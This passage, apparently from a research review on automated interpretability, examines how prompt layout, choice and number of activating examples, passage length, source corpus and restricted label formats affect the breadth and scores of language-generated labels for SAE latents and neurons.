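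Puri and colleagues also compared two ways of showing activations in the prompt. One prompt put brackets around the active words, with different brackets for weak and strong activations. The other left the sentence unmarked and added a list of the most relevant words with their values. For latents, the prompt with the list scored 0.02 higher on clarity and responsiveness and 0.03 higher on purity. For neurons, it scored 0.02 higher on responsiveness and 0.03 higher on purity, while clarity didn't change.

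Puri and colleagues note that this contradicts an earlier study by Choi and colleagues (2024). According to *Circuit Insights* (2025), that study covered highlighting, token–activation pairs and the number of examples. Choi and colleagues labelled neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, whereas Puri and colleagues ran this test on latents of Gemma 2 2B, so the best layout may depend on the subject model.

The layout may not be responsible for the difference. The published prompt with values also includes a request for "key themes and concepts", while the one with brackets is focused on the marked tokens, and the worked examples differ too. Any of these could have changed the scores, and the request for themes seems at least as likely as the layout to have affected how broad the labels are.

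### Worked examples

Adding worked examples had a larger effect. Puri and colleagues' labels for latents averaged 0.53 for clarity, 0.76 for responsiveness and 0.70 for purity with no examples, and 0.61, 0.81 and 0.73 with twenty. Five examples were enough for most of the gain. Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-4o as the explainer raised clarity by only 0.03. Using twenty examples increased the average prompt length from 1,423 to 3,393 tokens and the price of labelling a thousand latents from $2.13 to $5.09.

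Clarity, which mainly tracks precision, rose most, so the extra examples may have made the labels less general. But purity, which mainly tracks recall, should have dropped if the labels had only become narrower. It rose slightly, which suggests that the labels also improved in other ways.

The explainer may also copy the breadth of the labels in the worked examples. One of Puri and colleagues' examples marks "United States", "threats" and "U.S." in two sentences and gives the label "U.S. deterrence policies and moral stance on global threats". None of the marked words refers to a moral stance, so the label depends on context that the instructions say to ignore. An explainer that imitated this example would write narrow labels about themes. The next example marks "all" in three unrelated sentences and gives the label "Presence of the word 'all'". Imitating it would produce labels that name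 words and leave out their context.

The example in Delphi's prompt marks parts of three idioms, including "over the moon", and gives the label "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment". The condition about sentiment goes beyond the evidence, because three positive passages can't show that the unit would be inactive on a negative idiom. In the version with reasoning steps, the sample reasoning adds this condition at the end, after a check for missed patterns. An explainer that followed the example would keep looking for conditions to add, which could make its labels too specific.

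Puri and colleagues varied the number of worked examples. Testing whether explainers copy the breadth of the sample labels in those examples would require keeping the passages the same and changing only the labels, for instance from "common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment" to "common idioms".

### Equal scores, different labels

Activation values and reasoning steps may change the label even though they hardly changed the scores in Paulo and colleagues' results. They used random negatives, against which "the word *stop*" scores slightly higher than "*stop* after *don't* or *won't*", even though the first label covers 18 times as many passages. Their test could therefore have missed even large shifts towards general labels.

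Averages can also hide changes that cancel out. If a new prompt raises the scores of half the labels by 0.10 and lowers the scores of the other half by 0.10, the average stays the same even though every label has changed.

Comparing the wording of two labels can miss a difference in breadth. Van der Ben and colleagues found that changing the corpus, the examples or the explainer left labels similar in meaning, even when the scores changed substantially. "The word *stop*" and "*stop* after *don't* or *won't*" would probably count as similar too, since both are about the same word, even though the second is narrower. A scorer can measure breadth more directly by applying both labels to the same pool of passages and counting how many each one covers.

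The clearest case of a prompt changing how broad the labels are comes from Lin and colleagues. Their prompt for a model trained on Python replaced labels like "snippets of code" with much narrower ones. But the prompt also contained information about that model, which a change of layout does not add.

### Separating the prompt's effect from chance

An explainer can produce different labels for the same unit from the same prompt, because language models usually generate text partly at random. Comparing one label from each of two prompts therefore can't show which differences come from the prompts. A proper test would use the same units and activating examples with both prompts, run each prompt several times, and score all the labels on the same passages.

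Let *d* be a unit's average score with the second prompt minus its average with the first, over *R* runs of each. Let *σ* be the standard deviation of a unit's score across repeated runs of one prompt. If the prompts make no difference to any unit, *d* will still vary between units, with a variance of

2*σ*²/*R*

Variance beyond this means that the prompts affect some units differently from others. Suppose *σ* is 0.04 and each prompt runs four times. Chance alone would give *d* a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.04²/4), or about 0.03. If the observed standard deviation is 0.08, the part due to the prompts is √(0.08² − 2 × 0.04²/4), or about 0.075. The choice of prompt would then matter a great deal for individual units, even if *d* averaged zero. With only one run of each prompt, we couldn't estimate *σ*.

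The same design works for breadth if *d* measures how many passages a label covers instead of its score, and if the passages include close negatives.

Van der Ben and colleagues came close to testing the effect of prompt wording, but their rewording experiment changed the labels rather than the explainer's prompt. They recommend that other researchers run similar checks and treat scores as unreliable if less than half of the variation in those scores comes from lasting differences between latents.

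When GPT-4o mini replaced Gemini Flash as the explainer, lasting differences accounted for 0.75 and 0.85 of the variation in detection scores in the two subject models, but only 0.48 and 0.29 of the variation in purity scores. The explainers may have written labels of different breadth, and this may have affected purity but not detection. However, purity was also unstable when only the examples changed, so the low purity figures may be due more to the score itself than to the labels.

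A direct test of prompts would be inexpensive. Running two prompts four times each on 500 latents would produce 4,000 labels. At the prices Paulo and colleagues give for Llama, writing all the labels would cost less than a dollar, and scoring them on 100 passages each would cost about $24. Using 1,000 passages per label would measure breadth more precisely and raise the total to about $240.

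## How the examples shown set the breadth of the label

A unit may be active on thousands of passages, but researchers usually show the explainer only five to a few dozen. The label will probably describe only one use of a word if all the passages show that use, and it may be so vague that it rules out almost nothing if they have little in common. The label's breadth therefore depends partly on which passages researchers show, how many, how long they are and which corpus they come from.

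### Strongest, random or evenly spread

The simplest method is to show the passages with the strongest activations. Bills and colleagues showed five, and van der Ben and colleagues showed ten. Puri and colleagues sampled at random from the 1,000 sentences with the highest activations, so that a few outliers wouldn't determine the label. This is still a narrow selection, because their corpus has about 89 million sentences. For a latent that is active on one sentence in a thousand, the top 1,000 are roughly the strongest 1% of its activating sentences.

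Random sampling gives every activating passage the same chance of being chosen, however weak its activation. N2G, an older labelling method described in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, uses up to 16 randomly sampled examples. A third sampling method is to rank the activating passages by activation strength, divide them into ten equal groups (deciles), and take the same number from each.

Suppose a latent is active on 1,000 passages. The 200 with the strongest activations are all about cooking, and the other 800 are about chemistry. The top 40 passages would all be about cooking, so a label that described them accurately would have a recall of only 20%. A random sample of 40 would include eight cooking passages on average, and a sample of four from each activation decile would include exactly eight.

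Random and decile sampling therefore give the same mixture on average, but decile sampling guarantees it in every prompt. With 40 random examples, the chance of missing the strongest decile is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%. With ten examples it is 35%, so decile sampling is more useful when the prompt contains few examples.

Some researchers combine the strongest examples with a sample of others. *SAEBench* (2025) gives the explainer the strongest passages and others sampled with probability proportional to their activation. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* reports the numbers as ten of the strongest passages and five sampled ones. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quarter of the activations.

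### Why the strongest examples look cleaner

People often find an obvious pattern in the examples that activate a latent most strongly, but no clear pattern in the weaker ones. EleutherAI observed in 2024 that weak activations tend to be less related to the concept the latent seems to represent, especially in SAEs with fewer latents.

This happens partly because an SAE's encoder measures, roughly, how far the subject model's activations point in a particular direction. A very high value usually requires text that closely matches what the latent represents, but loosely related text can produce a low value. This may be why the latent for words about time was weakly active on "Republican".

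The strongest examples also look consistent because of how researchers select them. If a latent responds to two subjects but activates more strongly on one, the strongest examples may all be about that subject and leave out the other.

### Comparing the three methods

Paulo and colleagues compared the methods on more than 500 latents of Gemma 2 9B. As usual, Llama wrote each label from 40 examples of 32 tokens. They tested each label on 100 passages that activated the latent, ten from each decile of activation strength, and 100 random passages that did not. The table gives the median scores.

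| Examples shown | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Equal numbers from each decile | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

Labels written from the strongest examples were better at rejecting inactive passages, but they missed more of the activating ones, especially in the lower activation deciles. Labels written from the broader samples also did worse on weak activations than on strong ones, but the drop was smaller. Paulo and colleagues describe the labels from the strongest examples as concise and specific, and warn that the others can be too broad.

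The test favours broad sampling in two ways. First, it gives weak activations as much weight as strong ones, so the test passages resemble the examples in the broader samples. EleutherAI, which found the same pattern in GPT-2, noted that matching the examples to the test passages should raise scores. Second, the inactive passages were random, so the test could hardly penalise a label for being slightly too general. The embedding score, which depends on similarity of meaning, was higher for labels based on the strongest examples, perhaps because those labels name a subject more clearly.

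A test made up mostly of strong activations would favour narrower labels. SAEBench gives the scorer 14 passages per latent: two from among the strongest, two from the weighted sample and ten random ones. A label that missed both weighted passages could still be right on 12 of the 14, or 86%.

### The buffer and food latents

Paulo and colleagues describe two latents for which the choice of examples had opposite effects. The first, in layer 8, is active on "buffer" and similar words. The explainer wrote a label about "something that separates, shields, or protects one thing from another" when it was shown the strongest examples, and a label that also included "buff, buffs, or Buffy" when it was shown a sample from the whole range of activations.

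The narrower label scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, and the broader one scored 0.95 and 0.93. If the scorer rejected nearly all the inactive passages, a detection score of 0.74 means it accepted only about half of the activating ones. The explainer had described the strongest examples correctly, but the latent was also active on words unrelated to protection.

Even the better label may have the wrong breadth. It mentions zones and cushions, perhaps only because they occur near "buffer" or mean something similar. If the latent responds to the letters "buff", a label based on those letters would be shorter and more precise. Random inactive passages would rarely mention cushions, so a detection score of 0.93 doesn't show whether they belong in the label.

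The second latent, in layer 32, is active on text about food. The explainer labeled it "Descriptions of food or events where food is involved" when shown the strongest examples, and added that these descriptions often mention leftovers. Its label from the whole range of examples was "Tokens often precede or succeed prepositions, articles, and words that signal possession or quantity", which describes almost any English sentence.

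The food label scored 0.89 on both tests. The vague label scored 0.57 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection, barely above the 0.51 for labels unrelated to their latents.

The latent was more specific than its vague label. To reach 0.89 on detection, the scorer must have accepted at least 78% of the activating passages, which came equally from all ten deciles, so most of the weaker examples also fitted the food label. The random sample probably contained the pattern, but Llama did not identify it among passages where it was less obvious.

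Neither method suits every latent, because a label based on only the strongest examples can miss a second use, and one based on a broader sample can miss the main use. The narrow "buffer" label describes the strongest passages well, so testing it only on those passages would not have revealed the problem with it.

For both latents, writing one label from each sample and keeping the higher-scoring one would have worked, because the scores differ widely. When two scores are close, chance may decide which label scores higher, and scoring against random inactive passages may favour the more general one. Another option is to sort the examples into groups before labelling them, which also changes the form of the label.

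### How many examples to show

If one use of a word accounts for a tenth of a unit's activating passages, a random sample of five passages will miss it 59% of the time, a sample of ten will miss it 35% of the time, and a sample of 40 will almost never miss it. Adding examples should therefore help at first and then make little difference, as Paulo and colleagues found.

| Number of examples | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
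|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| 20 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 40 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| 60 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.68 |

Van der Ben and colleagues suggest that the gain may come from labels becoming more general rather than more accurate. These scores can't rule that out, because the inactive passages were random.

Puri and colleagues' results suggest that showing more examples can make labels more precise. When they raised the number of sentences from 5 to 50, clarity, which tends to drop when a label becomes too general, rose from 0.56 to 0.60 for latents and from 0.63 to 0.69 for neurons. Purity also rose, by 0.04 for latents and 0.03 for neurons. But all the sentences came from the top 1,000 by activation, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the extra examples include weak activations. Fifty sentences also take up about 2,500 tokens, compared with about 330 for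 five.

Latents that are rarely active may not have enough examples to show. Van der Ben and colleagues wanted to show ten passages per latent, but only 143 of the 258 Pythia-160M latents that were active on their sample of the Pile were active on ten or more passages. The labels for the other 115 were based on fewer examples, in some cases perhaps only one. A label written from one passage could describe its topic, its grammar or a single word, and nothing in the prompt would show which was right.

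Even with ten examples, the label depends on which ones are shown. For each latent, Van der Ben and colleagues drew five sets of ten passages from the top 100, generated a label from each set, and compared the labels using embeddings. The labels' average similarity was 0.89 for Pythia and 0.88 for Apertus-8B. When a language model reworded a label without changing its meaning, the similarity was about 0.95, so the labels changed more than rewording alone would explain.

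A change in simulation score after a new draw of examples is poor evidence that the label has improved or worsened. For one latent, all five labels were nearly identical, but their simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Van der Ben and colleagues attribute this to the test passages, which also changed. Across all the Pythia latents, the average simulation score ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 between draws, while the average detection score stayed between 0.61 and 0.63.

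### How long the passages should be

If a unit depends on context that isn't in the passage shown to the explainer, the explainer can't include that context in the label. For example, a latent might be active on "he" only in obituaries. If the passage is too short to show that it comes from an obituary, the explainer might write "the word *he*", which is too general.

Paulo and colleagues tried different passage lengths and found no significant change in scores. They say 32 tokens are enough for most latents, but expect their method to miss those that depend on longer text. They did not measure how many such latents there are, and an average over 500 latents could easily hide a small group. Longer passages would mean showing fewer examples or using a stronger explainer.

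Another of their results suggests that the group may not be negligible. The share of latents that never activated fell from 15% to 5% when they ran text through Gemma in 1,024-token stretches, the length used to train the SAEs, instead of 256-token ones. Some latents may therefore need several hundred tokens of earlier text to activate, in which case a 32-token passage would leave out most of the text they depend on.

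The position of the active token in the example also matters, because its activation depends only on the text before it. In Paulo and colleagues' examples, the active token can be anywhere. If it is the fifth of 32 tokens, the explainer is shown only four of the tokens that could have influenced it. SAEBench's windows have ten tokens on each side. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* puts the active token last, with up to 32 tokens before it, so all the context shown could have affected the activation. But the explainer then isn't shown the text that follows, which was the clue that led to the label "say 8".

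### Where the passages come from

A corpus can make a unit look narrower than it is. In a collection of computer code, the "buffer" latent would probably be active mostly on memory buffers, and nothing in the examples would lead the explainer to mention Buffy. The label would be right for that corpus but too specific for other text. A corpus in only one language has the same limitation.

Paulo and colleagues found that the choice of corpus made little difference to scores. The median detection score was 0.76 with the Pile and 0.74 with RedPajama-v2, and the median embedding score was 0.69 with the Pile and 0.67 with RedPajama-v2. A large difference would have been surprising, because both corpora are broad collections of mostly ordinary text.

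Van der Ben and colleagues compared a wider set of corpora: the Pile, C4 (a collection of web pages), Wikipedia and computer code. They used each corpus to write and score new labels for the same latents. Labels from different corpora had an average similarity of 0.84 for Pythia and 0.82 for Apertus, about the same as labels written by two different explainers. Changing the corpus changed the labels more than drawing new examples from the same corpus did.

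The corpus also changed which latents scored well. Differences between latents that persisted across corpora accounted for only 2% to 41% of the variation in scores, depending on the score and the model. Pythia's average simulation score was lower on code than on the Pile (0.57 compared with 0.71), but its average detection score was slightly higher (0.69 compared with 0.66). Some latents may be easier to describe in one kind of text. But scores were also unstable between the Pile and C4. Because these two corpora are similar, van der Ben and colleagues attribute much of the variation to chance in which passages were sampled.

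These comparisons don't show whether a label written from one corpus works on another, because each label's test passages came from the same corpus as its examples. A label about memory buffers, for example, could score well on code every time and still fail on other text.

Cleaning the corpus can also remove examples the explainer needs. Puri and colleagues split their text into single sentences, dropped the shortest and longest 5%, and removed any that contained only numbers or special characters. The remaining examples are tidier, but a latent that responds mainly to rows of figures would have lost much of its activating text. Its label might then describe only a minor part of what it responds to.

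### Showing inactive passages

In all these experiments, the explainer's prompt included only passages that activated the unit. The prompt showed that some tokens in those passages were inactive, but included no similar passages that failed to activate the unit.

Van der Ben and colleagues write that adding inactive passages makes labels less specific and more sensitive, meaning they cover more of the activating text. They credit this finding to Paulo and colleagues, who compared the strongest activating examples with broader samples of activating examples but did not test this claim. The claim probably comes from a misreading of that comparison.

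One would expect well-chosen inactive passages to have the opposite effect. If the activating passages include "don't stop" and "won't stop", an inactive passage containing "bus stop" is evidence against the label "the word *stop*". Random inactive passages would seldom help, so the explainer needs inactive passages that closely resemble the activating ones. In the invented corpus, only 1.91% of inactive passages contain "stop", so ten random ones would include the word about 18% of the time.

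In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, the researchers collect, for each latent, up to 50 passages on which it is inactive but a latent with a similar decoder direction is active. Paulo and colleagues proposed this kind of negative example. The researchers use these passages to test labels, not to write them. Passages of this kind could also go into the explainer's prompt, as long as the test used different ones. The researchers already take their labelling and test examples from separate articles.

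Close negatives could still lead the explainer to the wrong distinction. After seeing "bus stop" and "stop sign" among the inactive passages, it might write "*stop* used as a verb", which fits every example but is too general because it also covers "stop the car". Close negatives could also make a label too specific if the explainer treats an accidental difference between the active and inactive passages as a condition.

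Close negatives would take up space in the prompt, but losing some activating examples may not matter much. In Paulo and colleagues' tests, labels from 20 activating examples scored only 0.02 lower on detection than labels from 40. An experiment could therefore replace half of the 40 examples with close negatives and risk little. The test passages would also need to include close negatives, because random ones would hardly show a gain in precision.

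## Restricting the form of the label

Prompts and examples influence a label's breadth only indirectly, because the explainer can still answer in any words. Researchers can also restrict the answer by penalising phrases that would suit almost any unit, supplying a list of permitted names, requiring a notation that marks how general each part of the label is, or asking for several labels.

### Penalising common phrases

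A vague label such as "objects" is rarely false, so a method that picks the most likely description will often choose one. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) introduced MILAN, which lowers a label's score if people would also use it for many other neurons. MILAN predates labelling with large language models and works on image models.

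MILAN collects the 15 images that activate a neuron most and marks the regions where the activation is strongest. Call this set *E*. For each candidate label *d*, one network estimates *p*(*d* | *E*), the probability that a person would describe these regions with *d*. Another estimates *p*(*d*), the probability that a person would use *d* for any neuron. The best label is the one with the highest pointwise mutual information:

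pmi(*d*; *E*) = log *p*(*d* | *E*) − log *p*(*d*)

In this form, the formula produced clumsy wording because it also penalises common words such as "the". Hernandez and colleagues therefore multiplied the second term by a weight, λ, of 0.2. They also considered only the roughly 50 candidates to which the first network had assigned a high probability.

One neuron in the paper is active on grass near animals, but not on grass alone. The probabilities below are invented, and the last three columns give the score (with natural logarithms) for different values of λ.

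| Label | Probability for this neuron | Probability for any neuron | λ = 0 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "grass" | 0.20 | 0.02 | −1.61 | **−0.83** | 2.30 |
| "grass near animals" | 0.10 | 0.0002 | −2.30 | **−0.60** | 6.21 |
| "grass near brown cows" | 0.005 | 0.000002 | −5.30 | **−2.67** | 7.82 |

The common phrase "grass" scores highest with no penalty but is too general, while the full penalty favors "grass near brown cows", which is too specific. A weight of 0.2 selects the right label here, but might not with other probabilities. At λ = 1, a label that is 100 times rarer than another scores higher if it is more than 1% as likely for the neuron. At λ = 0.2, it has to be more than about 40% as likely. The weight therefore controls how broad the labels are, but Hernandez and colleagues used the same value for every neuron, even though neurons differ in breadth.

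The penalty is also smaller for rare wording, even when the meaning is not much narrower. For example, the rare word "sward" would receive a smaller penalty than "grass", though it covers much the same images.

Hernandez and colleagues tested MILAN on four image models that they had left out of its training. They used BERTScore, a standard measure of text similarity, to compare its labels with labels written by people. MILAN scored between 0.31 and 0.38, which was 0.01 to 0.08 higher than the same captioning network without the penalty. But human labels are an imprecise standard, because labels that different people wrote for the same neuron scored only 0.17 to 0.27 against one another, depending on the model.

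Some labels stayed vague despite the penalty. MILAN gave the label "similar color patterns" to a neuron that a person had labelled "sea life", and the paper attributes such failures to concepts missing from the training data. The penalty only affects which candidate label is chosen, so it can't help if no candidate mentions the sea.

The method was also expensive to set up, because Hernandez and colleagues paid eight cents each for 60,000 descriptions of about 20,000 units, or about $4,800 in total. Today's explainers would not need to be trained on such descriptions. A researcher could instead compare the probability that the explainer assigns to a label when the prompt includes the examples with the probability it assigns to the same label when the prompt leaves them out.

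The surprisal score that Paulo and colleagues use is closely related to pointwise mutual information, which by Bayes' rule also equals log *p*(*E* | *d*) − log *p*(*E*), the increase in the examples' log probability once the label is known. The score agreed only weakly with human ratings, so mutual information estimated this way may not be a good basis for choosing labels.

### Choosing from a fixed vocabulary

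A stricter method is to choose every label from a list. In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) did this for an SAE they trained on the image embeddings of CLIP, a pair of networks trained to give an image and its caption similar embeddings. Their list was the 20,000 most common English words, and each latent received the word whose text embedding was most similar to the latent's decoder direction. This needs no explainer and takes almost no compute per latent, but it relies on images and words sharing an embedding space.

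The vocabulary limits how specific a name can be. Rao and colleagues show pairs of latents that received the same name but responded to visibly different things. They then added more specific names to the vocabulary, and separately tried removing the shared name.

| Original name of both latents | After adding finer names | After removing the original name |
|---|---|---|
| "bridge" | "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" | "prague" and "lisbon" |
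| "tree" | "christmas tree" and "tree in field" | "ornaments" and "branches" |

Adding names corrected labels that were too general. When a name was removed, the method replaced it with the name of something that often appears in the same pictures, rather than a more general name such as "structure" or "plant". The replacements "Prague" and "Lisbon" are understandable, because Prague has a well-known arch bridge and Lisbon a well-known suspension bridge, but either label would lead a reader to expect a latent for a city.

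The method always returns the nearest word, even if no word is close to the latent. A low similarity gives some warning of this. In a user study, people looked at the images that activated each latent most and judged whether the images had something in common and whether the name fitted. Latents with a low similarity to their names were less likely to show a consistent concept. Researchers could therefore leave a latent unnamed if its similarity is below some threshold, much as some prompts let an explainer decline to give a label.

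Rao and colleagues used such a threshold in a small test on images that people had tagged with attributes. They used the tags as the vocabulary and merged latents with the same name. The intersection over union between the images found by a named latent and those with the matching tag was 18.3%, which for a single label would correspond to an F1 of about 0.31. Searching for the tag directly with CLIP did slightly better, at 22.0%.

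Vocabulary size matters even more for large SAEs. With 20,000 permitted names and 131,000 latents, about 85% or more of the latents would have to share a name with another latent. Allowing every two-word combination would raise the number of names to 400 million, but most would be meaningless, and some would be too specific.

Rao and colleagues suggest that users could choose a vocabulary to suit the level of detail they need. This would work best where people already know the distinctions that matter, as engineers do with types of bridge, because users have to know which names to add. In the examples above, the finer names came from people who could see what distinguished the latents.

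### A notation with explicit levels

*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) restricts the grammar of labels instead of the vocabulary. Its notation is modelled on regular expressions, which programmers use to describe patterns of characters, but it can also describe meanings. Three kinds of component specify how widely a term applies, and a fourth narrows the result.

| Component | What it matches | Example | Text it covers |
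|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | The exact text | `[:symbol color:]` | "color" |
| Lexeme | Any form of the word | `[:lexeme color:]` | "colors", "coloring" |
| Field | Anything related in meaning | `[:field color:]` | "red", "blue" |
| Context | A pattern within one subject | `@{:context politics:}([:field color:])` | "a blue state", but not "blue skies" |

A label can contain several components in sequence, and a vertical bar means "or". One label for the invented "stop" latent would be `([:symbol don't:]|[:symbol won't:])[:symbol stop:]`. This label would be too general without the part in round brackets, and too specific with only one of the two alternatives.

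One free-text label begins "Mentions of time durations associated with prison sentences" and then gives lengths from months to years. Boggust and colleagues translate it into the notation as `@{:context prison sentences}([:field duration:])`. The field allows any duration and the context limits the label to prison sentences, so it covers "sentenced to 30 years in prison" but not "spent four years living in California".

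The prompt instructs the explainer to try the components in order, from exact text to word forms to related meanings, and to add a context only if all the examples share a topic that the label doesn't already imply. These instructions favour the narrowest component that fits, but if all the examples happen to concern politics, the explainer may add a political context that the latent doesn't depend on.

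Boggust and colleagues compared this format with two free-text prompts from Neuronpedia, one based on Bills and colleagues' method and the other on Paulo and colleagues'. GPT-4o mini wrote and scored the labels for 100 latents per layer from one SAE for GPT-2 small and two for Gemma 2 2B. The scores below are averages for GPT-2 small, and the lengths are medians over all three SAEs.

| Measure | Bills prompt, 5 examples | Paulo prompt, 20 examples | Semantic regex, 10 examples |
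|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Detection | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Fuzzing | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Responsiveness | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Purity | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Length in characters | 55 | 139 | 41 |
| Identical labels from new examples | 12.2% | 0.0% | 33.6% |

The semantic regexes scored within 0.02 of the Paulo prompt on clarity for all three SAEs, but 0.12 to 0.19 lower on purity and 0.05 to 0.07 lower on detection. Boggust and colleagues describe the regexes as on a par with free text, which is fair for clarity but less so for purity and detection. Good clarity with low purity suggests that the regexes were too specific for some latents.

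The scorer may also have misread the notation, which it knew only from a short description. Boggust and colleagues found such errors, but when they replaced GPT-4o mini with GPT-4o on 520 latents, the gap in purity only fell from 0.13 to 0.12. This makes misreading a less likely explanation, unless the larger model has the same difficulty. The three prompts also showed different numbers of examples and used different thresholds for highlighting tokens, so the format may not explain all of the difference.

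The format adds little to the cost. Labelling every latent in the GPT-2 SAEs with GPT-4o mini would cost about $65 with this format, compared with $54 for the Paulo prompt and $68 for the Bills prompt. Explaining the notation makes the instructions longer, but the explainer receives fewer examples than with the Paulo prompt.

### Consistency and what readers understand

To test consistency, Boggust and colleagues took five latents per layer from GPT-2 small and labelled each one five times, with a new random sample of activating examples every time. They counted how often they got the same label. The test is strict because "the word *stop*" and "occurrences of *stop*" would count as different labels.

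It also favours short labels, because they have fewer words that could change. If each word had a 90% chance of staying the same, a three-word label would recur 73% of the time and a 23-word label only 9% of the time. The 0.0% for the longest labels therefore doesn't mean that their content changed every time.

Consistent labels are useful only if they also distinguish latents from each other. An explainer that answered `[:field word:]` for every latent would be perfectly consistent, but its labels would not distinguish any of them. Boggust and colleagues give an example where consistency is more useful, in which two latents from different layers of Gemma are both active on "Advertisement". Their free-text labels were "the word Advertisement" and "advertisement markers", but both received the label `[:symbol Advertisement:]`, which makes it easier to see that they may be duplicates.

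Boggust and colleagues ran a separate study to test how well people understood where a label stops applying. The participants were 24 AI experts from the researchers' own organisation, and the labels described 12 latents of GPT-2 small. Each expert read three free-text labels and three semantic regexes, all for different latents. For each label, the expert wrote three phrases that should activate the latent and one near miss that should not. The score was the highest activation among the three phrases minus the activation of the near miss.

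On average, people did as well or better with the semantic regex than with the free-text label for 9 of the 12 latents. One latent was active on forms of the phrase "expected to". Its free-text label added that the phrase often indicates anticipation or prediction, so one participant offered a sentence about not knowing the meaning of the phrase "expected to" as a near miss, but the sentence activated the latent strongly. The regex, `[:lexeme expect:][:symbol to:]`, didn't include this distracting detail.

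Another latent responds to days of the week within full sentences, but its regex, `[:field days of the week:]`, left out the sentence context. Many participants given the regex wrote only "Monday" or another single word, which activated the latent weakly. The free-text label mentioned specific events and led people to write longer phrases, which activated it more strongly.

The researchers chose latents for which both labels were accurate, so the study compares how readers understand accurate labels, not how often each format produces them. The result is also tentative because the study used only 12 latents. Still, asking readers for near misses tests a label's breadth better than asking whether it sounds plausible, because they have to work out where the label stops applying.

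The notation leaves some ambiguity. One latent is active on the names of famous musicians, such as Taylor Swift, but its label, `[:field musician:]`, also suggests words like "guitarist", because a field can mean either members of a category or words with similar meanings. The notation also doesn't specify whether "fruit" includes "Fruit".

Because the components have explicit levels, researchers can compare the form of labels across a whole model. Boggust and colleagues labelled 1,000 latents per layer and found that labels from later layers had more components and used more fields. They interpret this as evidence that later latents are more complex and abstract. But these counts measure the explainer's labels, so they would also rise if the explainer became less certain and wrote more complicated labels.

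The "or" operator can represent a latent with two unrelated meanings. For the hypothetical latent that responds to Socrates and Los Angeles, `[:symbol Socrates:]|[:symbol Los Angeles:]` would cover both without covering every other proper name. Boggust and colleagues found that the label could become a long, incoherent list when a latent had many meanings.

### Several labels for one unit

Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025), avoid this by sorting the examples before labelling them. PRISM, their method, works in three steps:

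1. It runs 512-token excerpts of web text through the subject model and ranks them by the unit's average activation. It takes 1,000 excerpts, evenly spread by rank, from the top 1%.
2. A separate model turns each excerpt into an embedding, and a standard algorithm called *k*-means sorts the embeddings into five groups of similar texts.
3. An explainer, Gemini 1.5 Pro in the main experiments, reads the 20 excerpts with the highest average activations in each group and writes one label for the group.

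If a neuron responded to both presidents and special occasions, the two subjects could fall into separate groups, each with a precise label. Together, the labels would have higher recall than either alone.

Kopf and colleagues tested the labels by adapting *CoSy* (2024), an evaluation method developed for image models. A language model writes ten texts for each label, and the researchers compare the unit's average activation on these with its activation on 1,000 random texts. The score is AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. An earlier version of *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) reports a sample of 60 units per model, 20 from each of three layers.

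| Units | Best of PRISM's five labels | Average of the five | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-2 small latents | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma Scope latents | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.62 |

Kopf and colleagues emphasise the first column, but PRISM has five chances to produce a good label, while the competing methods were scored on one. Each label is scored using only ten texts, so the best of five can score well partly by chance. If those texts activated a neuron no more than random ones did, the label's score would have a standard deviation of about 0.09, and the best of five such labels would average about 0.61. The results for neurons are still clearly above 0.61, especially for GPT-2 XL. A fairer comparison would let each competing method write five labels and keep the best.

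The average is closer to what a reader would find by picking one of the five labels at random. By that measure, PRISM scored about the same as the older OpenAI labels for GPT-2 XL and worse than the best competing method for the other three sets of units. Its labels for latents scored particularly badly. Puri and colleagues found a similar gap between latents and neurons, so the problem is probably not unique to PRISM.

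PRISM's main potential advantage is better recall, which neither column measures. To measure it, a scorer would have to read natural activating passages and count how many fit at least one of the five labels. The test would also need close negatives, because each added label can introduce false alarms but can never lower recall.

### Splitting one concept into five

PRISM always forms five groups, even if a unit responds to only one thing. Kopf and colleagues describe a Gemma Scope latent for time. Nearly all of its five labels mention units of time, in slightly different contexts. Each label may be too specific, and a reader has to notice that they describe a single concept. If a unit responds to more than five things, some will end up in the same group, and that group's label may be too general.

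To help readers recognise these cases, Kopf and colleagues embed the five labels and average the similarity of every pair. A high average suggests that the labels describe one concept rather than several. In a small study, seven people labelled groups of excerpts for eight units and rated how closely the labels belonged together. Their ratings generally agreed with the automatic score. For one GPT-2 XL neuron with very mixed labels, the human rating was 0.40 and the automatic score was 0.38.

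Increasing the number of groups raised the score of the best label but lowered the average, which Kopf and colleagues attribute to splitting coherent patterns. The best score may also have risen partly because there were more labels to choose from.

The way PRISM groups excerpts could also make labels too specific. Its embeddings represent each excerpt as a whole and ignore which tokens activated the unit. For the "stop" latent, PRISM might therefore sort excerpts containing "don't stop" by topic, with one group about sport and another about music. The explainer could then write "*don't stop* in discussions of sport", which adds a condition the latent doesn't have. Grouping short passages around the active tokens might reduce this risk, but it would hide any context further away.

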